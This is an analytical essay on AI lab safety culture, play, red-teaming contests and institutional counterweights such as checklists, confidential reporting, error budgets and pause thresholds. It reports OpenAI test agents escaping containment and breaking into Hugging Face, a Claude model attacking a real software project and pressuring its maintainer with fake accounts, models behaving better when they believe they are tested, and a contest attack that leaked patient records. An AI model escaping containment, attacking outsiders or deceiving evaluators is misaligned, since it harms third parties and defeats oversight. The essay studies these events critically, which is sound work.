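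The dismissals came months after the attack, so they can't have helped to cause it, but they may reduce psychological safety. The letter describes current staff as "afraid to speak". That fear could weaken safety norms whatever OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals were, because colleagues have to decide what is safe to say without knowing those reasons.

The letter's signatories also gave OpenAI some credit, saying they were defending an open culture that the company had prized. If they are right about the earlier culture, people at OpenAI could speak freely in May and June, and the company still failed to act on what they had noticed. Openness lets people raise concerns, but someone else has to be responsible for acting on them.

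### A British test on the live internet

Commercial pressure is a weaker explanation for an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models but doesn't sell them. During a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute concluded that no harm resulted.

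Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the test ran with internet access turned on and safeguards against hacking turned off. Unlike the OpenAI agents, the model did not have to escape before it could attack anyone. Anthropic still called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines whether the model attacked because it took everything for a simulation. The model attacked just as often when the institute replayed the scenario and told it that its target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary work.

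These results are about the model, and we learn little from them about the attitudes of the people who ran the test. The testers' decision to combine a live internet connection with missing safeguards does bear on the claim. Either can be reasonable alone, since testers may need the internet to make a task realistic and need to remove filters to see what a model can do. But with both at once, a stranger's software project depended on the model's good behaviour, which was in doubt.

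The institute had no product to launch, and there is no evidence that its staff treated the work as play. Technical surprise and the habits of testing are therefore more likely explanations. Testers, like the hack-week engineer, can come to assume that a test is contained even when they have left a way out.

### Grok's rebellious streak

Elon Musk's company xAI introduced Grok in 2023 as a chatbot with "a rebellious streak" and advised people who hated humour not to use it. In January 2026, users of Musk's social network X were using Grok to turn photographs of real women, and some children, into sexualised images. ABC15 reported raids, fines and investigations in several countries, and a backlash against explicit and antisemitic material that Grok had produced shortly after product updates.

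Surprise is a poor excuse here, because people had been using image tools to make fake nudes of strangers for years, and other companies had built filters to stop it. Anyone who reviewed the feature before release should have thought of this misuse within minutes.

A company can market its product as irreverent and still take safety seriously, so Grok's advertising doesn't show how its engineers work. Grok's irreverent branding would be evidence for the claim only if it had changed a decision, for instance if a manager had rejected a filter because it would make Grok prim.

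A playful image could plausibly give a company a commercial reason to make its chatbot refuse less. If a chatbot's main attraction is that it will say and do what rivals refuse to, every new safeguard makes it a little more like the competition. In that case, it would make little sense to ask whether play or revenue was to blame, because xAI was selling the playfulness.

In January, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features in the EU. This investigation is the right place to look for an effect of playful culture on internal decisions. A finding that X did no proper assessment would show that a check was missing, but showing why would take internal messages or testimony. The missing model card for Grok 4 and xAI's loosened safety commitments give some reason for suspicion, but a company can neglect safety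 without having a playful culture.

### When the law recognises an experiment

OceanGate's label "experimental" had no official standing for a commercial submersible. The equivalent label can matter a good deal to an AI company in the European Union, because the AI Act has an exemption for research.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue the law therefore doesn't cover tests like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. That argument seems to fit OpenAI's main model in the Hugging Face attack, which was an internal prototype that the company didn't plan to release. It is weaker for any model that was already on sale when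 the test took place.

The exemption may not apply, because it excludes "testing in real world conditions" and this test led to a break-in at another company's servers. A defence lawyer would answer that OpenAI designed a laboratory test and that an accident doesn't change what kind of test it was. That answer is less convincing because the test had internet access from the start. The Act also requires companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may arise from developing them, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. But it is unclear how far that duty covers a separate prototype that never reaches the market.

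The exemption has a sensible purpose, because researchers would get little done if every failed experiment needed the paperwork of a finished product, and some of those experiments are meant to make AI safer. Exempt testing must still comply with other EU law. But the exemption applies according to a model's status, even though the danger depends on what the model can do and what it can reach. A prototype may be more capable than any model on sale and have fewer safeguards.

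If the European Commission decides that an escape onto the internet ends the exemption, companies will have a stronger reason to contain their tests. But they could still run an equally careless test without breaking the Act, as long as nothing escaped.

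## When does play make a team safer?

Play can make a team safer if the players look for faults and someone with authority deals with what they find. Organisations use games to look for flaws in AI models, rehearse emergencies and encourage junior staff to report hazards. But few researchers have checked whether these games change how people behave at work. The most direct test of whether a game improves reporting used a board game for junior doctors, and it found a clear improvement in only one of two hospitals.

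### In defence of playing

Supporters of play can argue that it makes criticism easier because actions in a game don't carry their usual meaning, the same feature that worries its critics. An engineer who tells a meeting how a colleague's billing agent could cheat customers is criticising that colleague, who may outrank her, but in a game to see who can break the agent, the same remark wins her a point. A solemn team also isn't necessarily careful, because people who take a project very seriously can be the least willing to imagine it failing.

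Games also let people practise for events that nobody would cause on purpose. If OpenAI had spent an afternoon playing through an imaginary escape before its agents really got out, it might have seen that it needed clearer rules about who could stop a hacking test.

Team members may assume that a doubt raised in play isn't sincere, as they might with the objections of an appointed devil's advocate. So although play may make doubts easier to voice, it may also make them easier to ignore unless somebody writes them down and follows them up after the game.

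### Prizes for breaking AI models

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. A red-teaming competition partly avoids the problem a devil's advocate faces, because nobody can dismiss a successful attack as opinion.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest on the Gray Swan Arena, an online platform where people competed for money to make AI agents misbehave. Live leaderboards showed the results. In one successful attack, an AI assistant looked up and disclosed another patient's medical records. The organisers added contestants' attacks to open benchmarks so developers could keep testing models against them.

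Other contests recruit members of the public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes one that America's National Institute of Standards and Technology held in late 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Any US resident could apply, and the 457 people who enrolled tried to make three language models break their own rules. In a Singapore challenge, participants looked for bias across nine countries and languages. A company's engineers would struggle to find bias in a language none of them spoke.

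These contests are good evidence that competition can uncover flaws, but weaker evidence about the teams that build the models. A developer becomes safer only if it repairs the flaws, and ideally it also learns to stop making them.

Leaderboards might also tempt contestants to keep discoveries to themselves. *Benefits and detriments with respect to the ethics and sustainability of gamification* (Xi, Rousi and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Liu and Hu on gig workers. Gamified work made the workers more confident, which reduced their tendency to hide knowledge, but it also made them brood about work, which increased that tendency. Paying only for flaws that contestants report in full should reduce the temptation.

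### A harmless game that dulled guilt

A contest at Australian universities suggests that a game can change its players even if it harms nobody. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week competition in which 108 student teams built AI-driven bots to sway a fictional presidential election. The voters were 4,000 AI characters on a social network built for the contest, so the students weren't misleading real voters. The organisers hoped that practising manipulation would teach students to recognise it.

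After the contest, the students were less likely to agree that deliberately spreading misinformation would make them feel guilt, shame or regret. Their median answers rose from 1–2 to 3–4 on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). What they said they would be willing to do, for instance on an employer's orders, hardly changed. They were also no more confident at spotting bots.

If the result is right, the students kept their stated principles but lost some of the self-reproach that, in Bandura's theory, makes people follow them. However, the study had no control group, and only 83 students answered the second survey, after 256 answered the first. Students who felt uneasy about the contest may have dropped out. Others may have answered with their own bots in mind, and there is little reason to feel guilty about lying to a simulated voter.

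The scoring caused a separate problem. Teams earned points for likes and reposts as well as for changing the characters' opinions, and seven students described giving up on subtle persuasion and turning to spam. The teams' bots produced about 7 million posts, about 60% of everything on the platform. Vassar and colleagues now want to reward lasting changes of opinion, add a phase in which teams hunt for rivals' bots, and hold weekly debriefings.

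### Rehearsing for a bad day

In a game day, engineers deliberately break part of their own system, within limits they have agreed beforehand, to see whether the backups work and people know what to do. They might disconnect a database on a Tuesday morning, when everyone is at work and someone is ready to reconnect it. Netflix automated a version of this with a playfully named program, Chaos Monkey, which shuts down the company's own servers at random.

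The closest research comes from hospitals. Some Canadian emergency departments rehearse emergencies in the rooms where they treat patients, and *Uncovering success stories* reports interviews with people who run these programmes. Nearly all the programmes used rehearsals to look for safety hazards. The organisers also thought that rehearsing together made teams less hierarchical and staff more comfortable speaking, though they have a reason to judge their own work favourably. They found that including administrators in the report afterwards worked well.

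*Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections* summarises a Swiss randomised trial by Stutz and colleagues in which 54 operating-room staff received hygiene training through a simulation and 31 through a video. Neither kind of training significantly improved psychological safety, though people in the simulation group said they were more willing to speak up.

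Rehearsal can also make people overconfident. *Unintended consequences of simulation* (MacLennan, Tallentire and Oliver, 2023) cites research in which medical students who trained in realistic simulations felt more confident than their peers but did no better in objective assessments. An AI team that has contained a pretend escape might likewise overestimate its ability to contain a real one.

A tabletop exercise is cheaper because participants only talk through an invented crisis. Axios reported that the US government held its first one on an AI incident in June 2024, with companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. According to SecurityWeek, the organisers planned to put the lessons into a playbook and test it in a second exercise.

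*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members whose government had backed an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. In the second round, an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download, so pressuring the first developer no longer solved the problem.

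The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. Participants in earlier American exercises also wanted a detailed response plan before any crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

It is much harder to show that people who rehearse respond better to a real emergency. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026) followed 23 teams of learners through up to 18 set milestones, but those milestones measure success within the exercise.

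It also matters which crisis a team rehearses. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are preparing for a political backlash after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. Their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. This might help a company survive the aftermath, but it does little to prevent the attack. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios, so they may also rehearse the technical response.

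### Four games about business ethics

Games can also teach ethics, though players don't always learn what the designers intended. For *If I played this game again, I would be unethical*, Zvereva, Xi and colleagues (2025) recruited 32 people through Tampere University in Finland to play four games that researchers had designed to teach business ethics. In a one-day workshop, each person played every game for 20 to 30 minutes and answered recorded interview questions in a private booth after each one.

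The interviews revealed 21 challenges, from confusing rules to peer pressure. Some players behaved unethically on purpose, to win by any means or to see what would happen. One player who had kept to their principles in a trading game said, "If I played this game again, I would be unethical." Another admitted that during a game about privacy they were thinking about the scores and not really about ethics. Many players felt too rushed to reflect on their decisions.

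Points and time pressure can therefore crowd out ethics even in a game about ethics, much as technical work did at the Oxford ethical hackathon. But the interviews covered only what people thought immediately after playing, so they can't show that anyone behaved worse in real life. Zvereva and colleagues also don't say how many players tried to win at any cost, or compare the players with the 15 other people who attended a lecture instead.

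The honest trader's remark might even mean that the game had worked, because a game about inequality in global trade can teach players that unfair rules push decent people towards cheating. Without a discussion afterwards, though, players may conclude only that cheats win. None of the four games ended with a group discussion, and many participants said they needed one.

### Feeling safe and speaking up

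Recent research often finds that workplace play increases psychological safety, but this research relies mostly on what people say about their feelings and relationships. ESSEC Knowledge's *How being playful at work can put you at ease* describes a study by Jinia Mukerjee and Anca Metiu of an Indian online travel company, where staff told jokes, played table tennis and pushed one another around in office chairs. After more than 500 hours of fieldwork, Mukerjee and Metiu concluded that voluntary play helped people voice opinions, criticise one another's work and admit mistakes.

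A safety team would want all of these habits. But observations and interviews at one successful company can't show whether playing table tennis led its staff to report more hazards. *Relaxing into differences and energizing into differences* (2024) has a similar limitation. It draws on 56 interviews and 70 hours of observation to explain how playing together helps people from different backgrounds take social risks. Restubog, Kiazad and Aquino, introducing a 2026 special issue on play in organisations, also link play to psychological safety, but they call for research on when play backfires.

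Managers may find it harder to make work fun than to make it competitive. *Promoting Fun or Competition?* (2026) tested two training programmes in an experiment with 228 employees. Four weeks later, people who had learned to make their work more competitive were doing so. Training people to make their work more fun had no such effect, and those who already felt detached from their jobs made their work less fun than before. The study measured motivation, so it's unclear whether either programme affected safety.

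In *The influence of leader humor on employee creativity*, a survey of 812 Chinese employees, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that people with humorous leaders were more likely to speak up, including about things that were going wrong. But Yam and colleagues linked such leaders to a more relaxed view of breaking norms. Both findings are correlations, and both could be true, since a boss who jokes might make it easier to mention a problem and also to ignore a rule.

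Ward, Ní Shé and colleagues (2019) directly studied safety reporting in *The co-design, implementation and evaluation of a serious board game*. They tested the game with 101 junior doctors in two Irish hospitals. Each player picked a card describing a safety incident and summarised it for the group, which let doctors discuss mistakes without confessing their own. The group then voted on which concerns staff should report.

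For several weeks before and after the game, junior doctors filled in questionnaires about incidents they had witnessed in the past week. In the first hospital, they reported the incident in 9 of 41 cases before the game and 14 of 29 afterwards, a statistically significant increase. In the second, they reported 13 of 47 before and 7 of 18 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study had no control group, and some doctors who answered the later questionnaires may not have played.

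The study also gives a reason not to treat psychological safety as a measure of reporting. Before the game, doctors in the first hospital rated their teams' psychological safety at about 5.5 out of 7 on average, yet interns there formally reported none of the 25 incidents they described in the early questionnaires. Many junior doctors thought filling in the reporting forms was a nurse's job, and some had never seen a senior doctor do it.

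### Four conditions for safer play

The condition with the most evidence is a score that rewards finding faults or acting safely. Points influenced how the Australian teams behaved, as they had with the traders in Ontario. *Use of Gamified Digital Tools in Daily Tasks of Health Care Workers* describes an American programme that used competitions to improve hand-washing, which machines monitored. Compliance improved by 96% and infections fell by 11%. Leaders also promoted the programme and staff got feedback on their performance, so these gains can't be attributed to the competitions alone.

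A second condition is that consequences can't leave the exercise. Containment protects outsiders almost by definition, and the hacking tests of 2026 illustrate the danger of incomplete containment. It may not protect the players' own attitudes, since the Australian students' guilt faded in a game with no real victims. Players can also take what they learn out of a sealed exercise. Someone who learns how to extract medical records from one AI agent could try the same method on another, so a contest needs rules about who may publish what.

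The evidence for debriefing is mainly opinion. Players in Tampere asked for it, and the organisers in Australia and Canada recommend discussing or sharing the results. The Irish board game was itself a guided discussion, which may be why it did some good. But none of these studies compared the same game with and without a debriefing.

The idea that play should have a marked start and end is mostly an inference from March's condition that play must eventually stop. The inference makes sense because people can't restore a rule if they don't know when they suspended it. But the Australian contest had a definite end, and the students' feelings had still changed when they answered the second survey. Ending play may therefore restore the rules more reliably than the players' earlier attitudes.

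A hack week could meet all four conditions. On Friday afternoon, teams could swap prototypes that run on invented customer data and earn a point for every fault they demonstrate. Another team would easily have earned a point for the hack-week engineer's password. The security team could then review the faults with everyone and assign someone to fix each one before the ordinary rules resumed.

Such a game would achieve little if the people with power ignored the results. In the first Irish hospital, Ward and colleagues held a workshop to help senior doctors respond better to juniors' concerns, but only 8 of the 240 consultants came. One junior doctor in the other hospital described a strong feeling that incident forms "just end up in a shredder".

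## Which institutional counterweights have worked?

Some counterweights have measurably reduced harm in other fields, including surgical checklists that teams actually use and inspectors whose pay doesn't depend on the firms they inspect. AI companies have relied mostly on rules they write, apply and can change themselves. OpenAI seems to have followed one such rule in August 2026, when it slowed work on a model it feared was too good at hacking. But Anthropic had dropped a similar promise six months earlier. Nobody has tested whether any of these measures counteract any effects of a playful culture, so the case for them is that they make checking depend less on how dangerous the work feels.

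### One checklist, two results

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. Before the anaesthetic, the team confirms who the patient is and which operation they need. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, and someone checks whether the patient has had any antibiotics they need. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms the count of instruments and sponges.

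Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to a town in Tanzania, and described the results in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*. They followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

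Ontario then told its hospitals to use surgical checklists and to report publicly how often they did. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

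One explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, which is suspicious for a new routine that interrupts surgeons three times per operation. The surgeon Lucian Leape favoured this explanation in an editorial published with the study. If he was right, this was another case of Goodhart's law, because the province had turned compliance into a public target.

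Other explanations imply a smaller benefit from the checklist. The study by Haynes and colleagues had no control group, and its hospitals knew that researchers were watching, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Ontario's patients were also less likely to die in the first place, which left less room for improvement. The Ontario figures rule out a halving of deaths but are compatible with a reduction of up to about a fifth.

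In a later Norwegian trial by Haugen and colleagues (2015), surgical departments at two hospitals adopted the checklist in random order, so that those still waiting served as a control group. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations, although the fall in deaths wasn't statistically significant. The checklist can therefore work in a rich country. Training may also matter a good deal. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied US veterans' hospitals that taught surgical teams to hold briefings and challenge one another. Deaths fell by 18% in a year at these hospitals, compared with 7% at those still waiting for the training.

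A checklist is attractive for an AI team because its questions stay the same during hack week. The question "Whose password does this program use?" would have caught the problem with the billing agent. But the hack-week engineer had already ignored a rule requiring two approvals, and she could have ignored a checklist too. The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets had a milder version of this problem, since some companies' first answers were too short to judge. A checklist is harder to skip if software blocks access to live systems until a second person completes it, much as remote control at Los Alamos kept staff away from the plutonium regardless of how careful they felt.

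### Telling NASA instead of the regulator

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. Through its Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes identifying details, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. A pilot who files a report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

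Pilots, controllers and others have since filed more than two million reports, so people have evidently trusted the promise of confidentiality for half a century. It's much harder to say how many lives the system has saved. Flying became safer over the same period because of better engines, cockpit warnings and training, and there was no comparable country without a reporting system to use as a control. The number of reports also can't show whether a hazard is becoming more common, because pilots choose what to report.

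Confidential reporting works against normalization of deviance. An engineer who skips an approval and gets away with it concludes that skipping is safe, but someone who reads fifty reports of skipped approvals can see the three that nearly ended badly. Rival AI companies could also use confidential reporting to warn each other. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran hacking tests in 2026 without their usual monitoring, and each might have reconsidered if it had read about the other's close calls.

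The protection for honest mistakes would only partly cover the hack-week engineer. She could report that she used the live system because the test copy was out of date, but a strict reader might call her shortcut deliberate. AI companies would also need an equivalent of NASA, a body that engineers trust and that has no power to punish them, and someone would have to act on the reports.

### No review, no grant

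American universities have ethics boards for research on people, but under federal rules these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A computer scientist who builds a surveillance tool from public data may never need a board's review. Stanford University created the Ethics and Society Review to cover this gap.

Researchers applying for certain AI grants must describe the risks their project poses to society and explain how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes. The university doesn't release the money until the researchers have completed the process.

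*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) reports on the first year of an ethics review panel, which considered 41 proposals. The panel's most common concerns included harm to minority groups and misuse of the results. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to repeat it. These results are self-reported, and there was no comparison group. The researchers may have been willing to repeat the review because they found it useful, or because it demanded little of them.

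The best feature of Stanford's panel is its timing. It reviews projects while they are still a few pages of text, before anyone has praised a demo. The Oxford hackathon teams were also most willing to discuss ethics at that stage. The panel doesn't need to persuade researchers that their work is dangerous, because even those who think the review is silly will take part to get the grant.

An AI company could withhold computing power in the same way, since large training runs need a great deal of it and someone already decides how to allocate it. But the company would be under more pressure not to wait. A Stanford professor loses little by waiting a few weeks for a grant, while an AI company may believe that it is losing its lead during the delay.

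### How to spend 43.2 minutes

Kroll and colleagues praised error budgets as a discipline that technology companies already accept. Suppose a company promises that its website will work 99.9% of the time. Over 30 days, the remaining 0.1% allows 43.2 minutes of failure. Engineers may use those minutes however they like, including on risky launches, but they must stop launching once the minutes run out.

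| Day | What went wrong | Minutes lost | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A new feature crashes the site | 20 | 23.2 |
| 11 | Someone enters a wrong setting | 15 | 8.2 |
| 19 | Another new feature crashes it | 12 | −3.8 |

From day 19, the team may release only urgent repairs and security fixes. The budget usually covers the most recent 30 days, so the first crash stops counting on day 34. The team then has 16.2 minutes left and can launch again. If only a tenth of visitors see an error, ten minutes of trouble usually uses up one minute of the budget.

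Under this arrangement, safety staff do not have to prove that the next launch is dangerous, an argument they usually lose, because everyone agreed on the limit when no launch was at stake. It also gives the people who most want to launch a reason to test carefully, since a crash today could block their feature next week. The evidence that it works comes mainly from the accounts of companies that use it, such as Google.

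It isn't obvious what an AI company should count. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, proposed that regulators set limits on the probability of disaster. As an illustration, they gave a limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons leading to a major global security risk. American nuclear regulators similarly require a reactor design to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. But a company can't track a 1-in-100,000 risk the way it tracks minutes of downtime, because it would probably have nothing to count until a disaster happened.

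Campos and colleagues would translate such a limit into pairs of measurable thresholds. Each pair combines a level of capability, such as succeeding at a particular hacking task, with how well the safeguards must work once a model reaches that level. For a fixed limit on risk, a more capable model needs better safeguards, and a company whose safeguards fall short has to hold the capability down. The weak point is the estimate that connects a test score to a real disaster, which Campos and colleagues would obtain partly by surveying experts.

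Another option is to count near misses. A company might allow its agents two serious breaches of their restrictions in any 60 days, then halt risky tests until it had explained both. OpenAI had two clear signs of trouble in the two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so under this rule it would have had to explain both before restarting its hacking tests. But it's easy to pick the right numbers in hindsight, and the on-call staff might not have counted the first alert as a breach.

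A budget of near misses could also discourage people from reporting them, because each report would bring a halt closer. Aviation avoids this by keeping reports separate from penalties. An AI company would do better to count only breaches that software detects.

Some recent proposals would set a budget for AI progress rather than for failures. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies cap the share of computing power they spend on making models more capable, and that independent auditors verify how they use their computing power. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that developers would agree not to cross until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would be based partly on perplexity,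 a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but that companies could game it. They note that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably score poorly on ordinary text.

These caps would slow careful and careless companies equally, while an error budget slows those that have been failing. The caps therefore address competition more than they improve anyone's habits.

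### A threshold that held

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in advance. The highest, "Critical", covers models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. According to Fortune (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development of any model that reached this threshold until the company had worked out further protections.

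On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof, which is how a threshold should work when mistakes may be irreversible.

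Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much other work involving Astra. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company said it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access.

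OpenAI's pause is the best evidence that a threshold can restrain an AI company under commercial pressure. It was the company's first pause in any development over safety concerns, according to Fortune, and it interfered with products as well as research. But the threshold may not have been the only cause. The Hugging Face break-in had become public less than three weeks before the announcement about Astra, and OpenAI names both the break-in and Astra as reasons for its slowdown, though it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the break-in specifically. A company with the same framework and no recent scandal might have interpreted its test results more leniently.

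The threshold also didn't cover a danger that had already occurred. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test, and OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company now plans to revise the framework. OpenAI says the revision will extend its safeguards to cover training as well as release. That would be an improvement, but a company could also use its power to revise the rules to weaken them.

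### A promise that didn't

Anthropic used that power in February 2026. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company had promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The new version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Voss (2026) writes in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that, in an interview with Time, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cited competitive pressure and the need for flexibility.

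A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies might take the lead, and the world could end up with more dangerous AI than if Anthropic had continued. A promise to stop would then not be a good one, because keeping it would make things worse. But every company can make the same argument about its rivals, and a safety rule that gives way when competitors speed up doesn't apply when people are most tempted to cut corners.

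Neither company described any of this as play, so the change supports the view that competition can loosen a safety norm without a playful framing. A counterweight that addresses only playful attitudes would not have stopped the change.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to alignment and related projects, as Rojas (2026) reports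 in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the six-week delay. StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him calling it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project want a much longer slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks it doesn't go far enough. Delaying one company's next big training run doesn't stop its rivals, or the many smaller improvements researchers make between runs.

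Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the state of the art and using it for research on making later models more capable. The aim is to slow a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can supervise them. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

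In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres per hour to 85. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

Gould and Bostock estimate only when superintelligence would arrive, but a delay can improve safety without changing that date much. If Anthropic's staff use the six-week delay to fix a security flaw that would let someone steal the model, it will have done some good even if rival companies don't slow down. Outsiders can't yet tell how well the company is using the time, because the delay runs until January.

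The delay shows that a company can slow down without a binding promise to do so. It also didn't hurt Anthropic much with investors, at least at first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. But it is hard for anyone else to rely on a slowdown that happens only when leaders feel able to choose it. Fortune (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, making this objection to earlier slowdowns in September. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

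### Who can say stop

Somebody has to notice that a threshold applies and have the authority to halt the work. OpenAI's Preparedness team used to have much of the responsibility for noticing. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among other teams (relayed in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

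"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Both sides agree that senior researchers lead the work on biological risks and on hacking, and OpenAI adds that these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two sides disagree about whether this is still a team. Constantin's original article argued that no single group now had the whole picture. That would be a loss, because different people at OpenAI had noticed different signs of trouble before the Hugging Face attack and nobody had put them together.

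*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice-president earlier in July, as its previous head of safety left. Safety staff who work alongside researchers can raise problems at the design stage, when changes are easy to make. But a manager responsible for both has to weigh every delay against her own research goals. After its fatal crash in 2018, Uber did the reverse and separated its operational safety staff from the developers.

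The August slowdown began about a week after the reported reorganisation, so the new arrangement didn't prevent OpenAI from applying its own threshold. One case under intense public attention isn't enough to show that the new arrangement works as well as the old one.

A more promising change is that OpenAI now pages its safety, security and research teams if its monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the on-call staff looked at a real alert and advised that the test could continue.

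The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. James March wanted the opposite at Irvine, with the burden of proof on established practice. Under the rule, an engineer on call no longer has to decide whether she has the standing to interrupt an expensive experiment, and it doesn't matter whether she thinks of the experiment as only a test. One drawback is the computing power needed for monitoring, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored work uses. The rule also leaves teams some discretion, because they are only "expected to" pause and the software doesn't pause the work automatically. OpenAI has published no figures on how often teams have paused their work.

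### Protecting the person who objects

Rules about who may stop a project don't help much if using them ends a career. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

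Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Americans who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers, usually 15% to 30%. In the study, employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where these rewards are most relevant because the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap is large, though the rewards may not explain all of it because health care may differ in other ways. The company that paid a bonus to employees whose warnings came true used a similar incentive.

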